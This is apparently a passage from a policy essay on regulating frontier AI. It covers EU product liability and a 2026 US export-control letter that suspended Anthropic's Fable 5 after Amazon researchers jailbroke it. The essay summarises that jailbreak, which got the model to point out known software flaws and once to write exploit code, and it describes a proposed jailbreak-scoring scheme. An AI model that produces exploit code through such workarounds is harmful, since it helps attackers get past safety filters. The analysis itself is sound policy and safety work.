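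The European Union has gone in the opposite direction with its new product liability directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, a third party's actions don't reduce the maker's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. If the patient had died in a German hospital and a court found that defects in the agent's filters contributed to the death, the developer could not reduce its liability by blaming the customer who launched the attack.

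## Export controls and licensing of AI models

Lawsuits usually come after the harm, but a government can act earlier by requiring developers to get permission before they supply a model, either to foreigners under export law or to anyone under a licensing law. The United States has no licensing law for AI models. In June 2026 it used export law instead, and Anthropic's newest public model became unavailable worldwide for more than two weeks.

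### The June order and the letter to Anthropic

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose.

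The order states that nothing in this part authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for AI models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order nevertheless created an official test of when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model: Claude Fable 5 for the public, with stronger safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 for a few Project Glasswing partners.

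On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to cut off access to two models, one of them Fable 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which customers were foreign nationals, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the US government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

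### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about the finding, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, the government imposed the export controls reluctantly, as a last resort. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

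Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow. Someone had got Fable 5 to examine a piece of software and point out a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. In one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic did not mention in its first statement but reported in *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it.

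If these tests were sound, the marginal risk from this jailbreak was close to zero, because an attacker could have used any of the other models. Anthropic had an interest in that result. But it also reports that the Commerce Department's testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, and Rozenshtein says the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that this one had become a weapon. The government could still be right that Anthropic handled the warning badly, which would be a reason to trust the company less but little evidence of how dangerous the model was.

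### The partial release and the lifting of controls

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption covered a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. All the organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

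By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. The company also promised to give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It described these promises as partly existing practice and partly its own proposals, so it is unclear how many the government had demanded.

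The government also kept some influence after the controls ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5.

### Deemed exports and "is informed" letters

The Commerce Department's authority to control exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through regulations that cover technology as well as goods. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

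Under the deemed-export rule, releasing technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export. If a chip company in Texas lets an engineer from India study controlled designs, it needs the same licence it would need to send the designs to India. Permanent US residents don't count as foreign persons.

BIS often invites public comment before it adopts a new rule. An "is informed" letter is much faster because BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export, and the requirement applies immediately. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* therefore finds nothing new in the method, but calls the Anthropic letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign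 national in the world.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. As Harvard Law Review explains, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That rule is a strange basis for cutting off civilian users elsewhere, such as a nurse in Canada, and the letter didn't specify what military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. The letter also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technology that is essential to national security. That provision fits an advanced AI model better, but neither provision makes it an export to let someone use a model on the developer's own machines.

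### Weights, answers or remote use

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5, running on a computer in Virginia, to check some code and receives an answer. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on which item is controlled.

The weights are the most natural thing to control, since they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's weights stay on the servers it uses, so controlling them would not affect the programmer in Toronto. It would affect foreign employees who work with the weights, possibly including some of the people best able to fix a jailbreak.

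In January 2025, BIS issued the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which put the weights of some advanced closed models on the control list and limited chip exports to many countries. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". When the administration wanted to restrict a model 13 months later, it had no category for weights that it was willing to enforce.

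The controlled technology could also be the model's answers, since a single answer may qualify and the developer clearly releases it to the user. But the letter named two models and no particular kind of answer, and it blocked all answers in advance, including ones about cooking and tax returns. BIS has said that potential access to technology isn't by itself a release. Under this reading, a ban on all answers would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

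The broadest reading, which treats any remote use as an export, is closest to what the letter demanded but has the weakest support in existing law. BIS has traditionally regarded cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and a Fable 5 user never sees the weights or the source code. The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model a controlled release.

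In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. There were no reports of a Senate vote by early December. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote use, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. The bill would apply only to technology that the government already controls, so BIS would still need a valid control on the model.

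The government could also use sanctions law to restrict AI models, since the Treasury already bans the supply of some cloud services to Russia. But the main sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. A customer challenged the Commerce Department's letter in court on 23 June, partly on that ground. The government lifted the controls a week later, before the legal questions were answered.

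### The access framework

OpenAI was about to launch its GPT-5.6 models while the controls on Anthropic were in force. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a general release in early July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

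The voluntary framework from the June order was ready by its deadline of 1 August. The White House refused to say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). By mid-September the government had produced 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

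The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents in early November, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, two of the gaps identified in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

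The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. No single step created a licensing system, but a developer that has seen a rival lose its best product will treat the next official request as an order. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, agrees about the letter, calling it the preclearance that the June order had ruled out. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when Fable 5 returned, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, which supports both groups' view.

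The argument is persuasive about the pressure on developers, though it rests mainly on one withdrawal and one delayed launch. OpenAI and Anthropic had let the government test models before release since 2024, when there was no such threat. If this is licensing, it lacks most of what makes a licence useful to an applicant. Someone applying for a pilot's licence, for example, can read the requirements, knows who decides and can appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action the worst version of a licensing system, because it was arbitrary and came after customers had started to rely on the model.

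### Amodei's proposal for a licensing law

Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had asked Congress to let the government stop dangerous models. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency laws were the right approach while the risks were unclear but are no longer enough. He wants a qualified third party to test every model above a certain level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. If the tests found an unacceptable risk, the government could "block or deter deployment". This power would cover only these four risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

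According to Anthropic's own summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Developers would test their own models, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of the results. This is weaker than testing by an outsider, because a reviewer may miss a danger that the developer never looked for.

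| | Letter of 12 June | Access framework | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Existing export law | Executive order | New law |
| Who assesses the model | Officials, after a report from another company | Government agencies, with a classified test | Independent evaluators or a government agency |
| Timing | Three days after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Before release, with power to reverse a release |
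| Models covered | Two named models | Those the NSA director designates | Those above a computing threshold, from large developers |
| Risks covered | An unspecified national security concern | Advanced cyber abilities | Four risks named in the law |
| Power to block | Yes, for foreign nationals | None officially | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable |

Amodei compares today's models to cars, aircraft and medicines, and would model the rules on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. He thinks the most powerful systems may soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter treatment, but he doesn't want to legislate for that yet. A person can therefore support licensing without accepting that current models are weapons.

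A law of this kind would not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total testing the model's safeguards before release, and Amazon's researchers still found something new within days. Any licensing law therefore needs a rule for jailbreaks discovered after release.

Anthropic has started drafting a system for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion, if Anthropic's tests were right. A technique that let beginners attack power stations would score high on all four and could justify an immediate shutdown. Someone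 other than the developer would need to check the scores, since a company with a popular product will be tempted to understate them.

### Objections to licensing

Officials who can approve AI models can also use that power to punish the companies that make them. The James Madison Institute warns that an approval process created with good intentions will become a political tool for whoever inherits it. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a company when the president's family has invested in its competitor. Patel raised a similar fear that regulators might call a model dangerous for criticising the government. The Pentagon was already in court over its designation of Anthropic when the June letter arrived, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the letter. Nobody has proved that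 the letter was revenge, but nobody could dispel the suspicion either, because the process had no published standards.

The James Madison Institute would keep testing voluntary. Developers would share important new models with the government a few weeks before release, as several already do. This avoids creating a new government power, but it depends on every developer agreeing, and a reckless company is the least likely to agree. It also leaves in place the export law that the government used in June. A better protection against abuse is a statute that specifies when officials may act, requires them to give reasons, sets a deadline and provides quick access to a court. The Center for American Progress would add public disclosure and let Congress overrule a restriction. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks any licensing of weights should include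 free-speech protections, even though courts haven't decided whether weights are speech. The *Bernstein* judges objected to the encryption rules because the rules lacked such protections.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping its cyber test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn from them. It could still publish which models it tests, its deadline for testing them and how a developer can appeal.

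Secret rules also favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the firms that had read the framework were large, while the government largely left out open-source developers. People make the same complaint about Anthropic's proposal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds partly address this complaint, since they exempt nearly all start-ups. But they don't help a fast-growing rival that has just crossed them and must now pay for the evaluators, security and lawyers that Anthropic already has.

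Export controls affect foreign staff and customers most directly. AI companies employ many researchers who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and a lasting control would make it hard to recruit them. Customers abroad found out in June that they could lose a service overnight. The European Union had just negotiated access to Mythos when it lost that access because of the letter. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that it is never good to have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. In a presidential memorandum a week before the letter, the United States had directed its own security agencies to make sure that no company could switch off an AI system they relied on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that the government then made Anthropic do the same to America's allies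 that it had sought to prevent at home.

Some of those customers may turn to Chinese models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors sell their own models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Axios, expects open Chinese models to be an attractive back-up for some purposes, but thinks no other country is close to matching America's chips and data centres.

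This objection is strongest against sudden bans. A predictable delay of 30 days would give a hospital in Lyon little reason to change suppliers. Still, no American licence can stop someone from downloading a model that a Chinese company has published. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) recommends the same mandatory safety tests for Chinese and American models, which would at least let regulators keep an untested model off American cloud services. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks export controls can still reduce the danger from published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

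### Controlling a hosted service like a weapon

A hosted model is easier to recall than a weapon. Anthropic, for example, withdrew Fable 5 within hours. Being able to withdraw a model that quickly would be very valuable if the model were helping people attack a power grid.

The June controls used this advantage crudely because export law sorts people by nationality. Arms exporters have few customers, and officials can inspect where the weapons end up. But anyone could use Fable 5 by opening an account, and a foreigner could hide their location or ask an American friend to pass on the answers. The R Street Institute argues that export controls can't work without physical points where officials can check the goods. Anthropic could comply only by cutting off Americans too, including people using the models to repair software.

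The concern in June was about one narrow ability, but the response also cut off the thousands of other uses that distinguish a general model from a bomb. The eventual remedy was a better filter for that ability. The filter blocked some honest programmers, but this did far less harm than a worldwide shutdown.

People expect access to weapons to be secure enough that even a few unauthorized people can't get in. A general model can't meet that standard because every model is vulnerable to jailbreaks, and Reddie warns that a rule assuming perfect control may be incompatible with having useful models. Officials therefore have to assess how much a particular jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, which they can't learn just from knowing that it exists.

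Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, concludes that the government needs options between inaction and a ban. For example, it could have the power to order a developer to block a single function within two days, or to limit that function to approved users while experts examine the evidence. It would then need to withdraw a whole model only if those measures failed or the danger was too urgent to wait for them.
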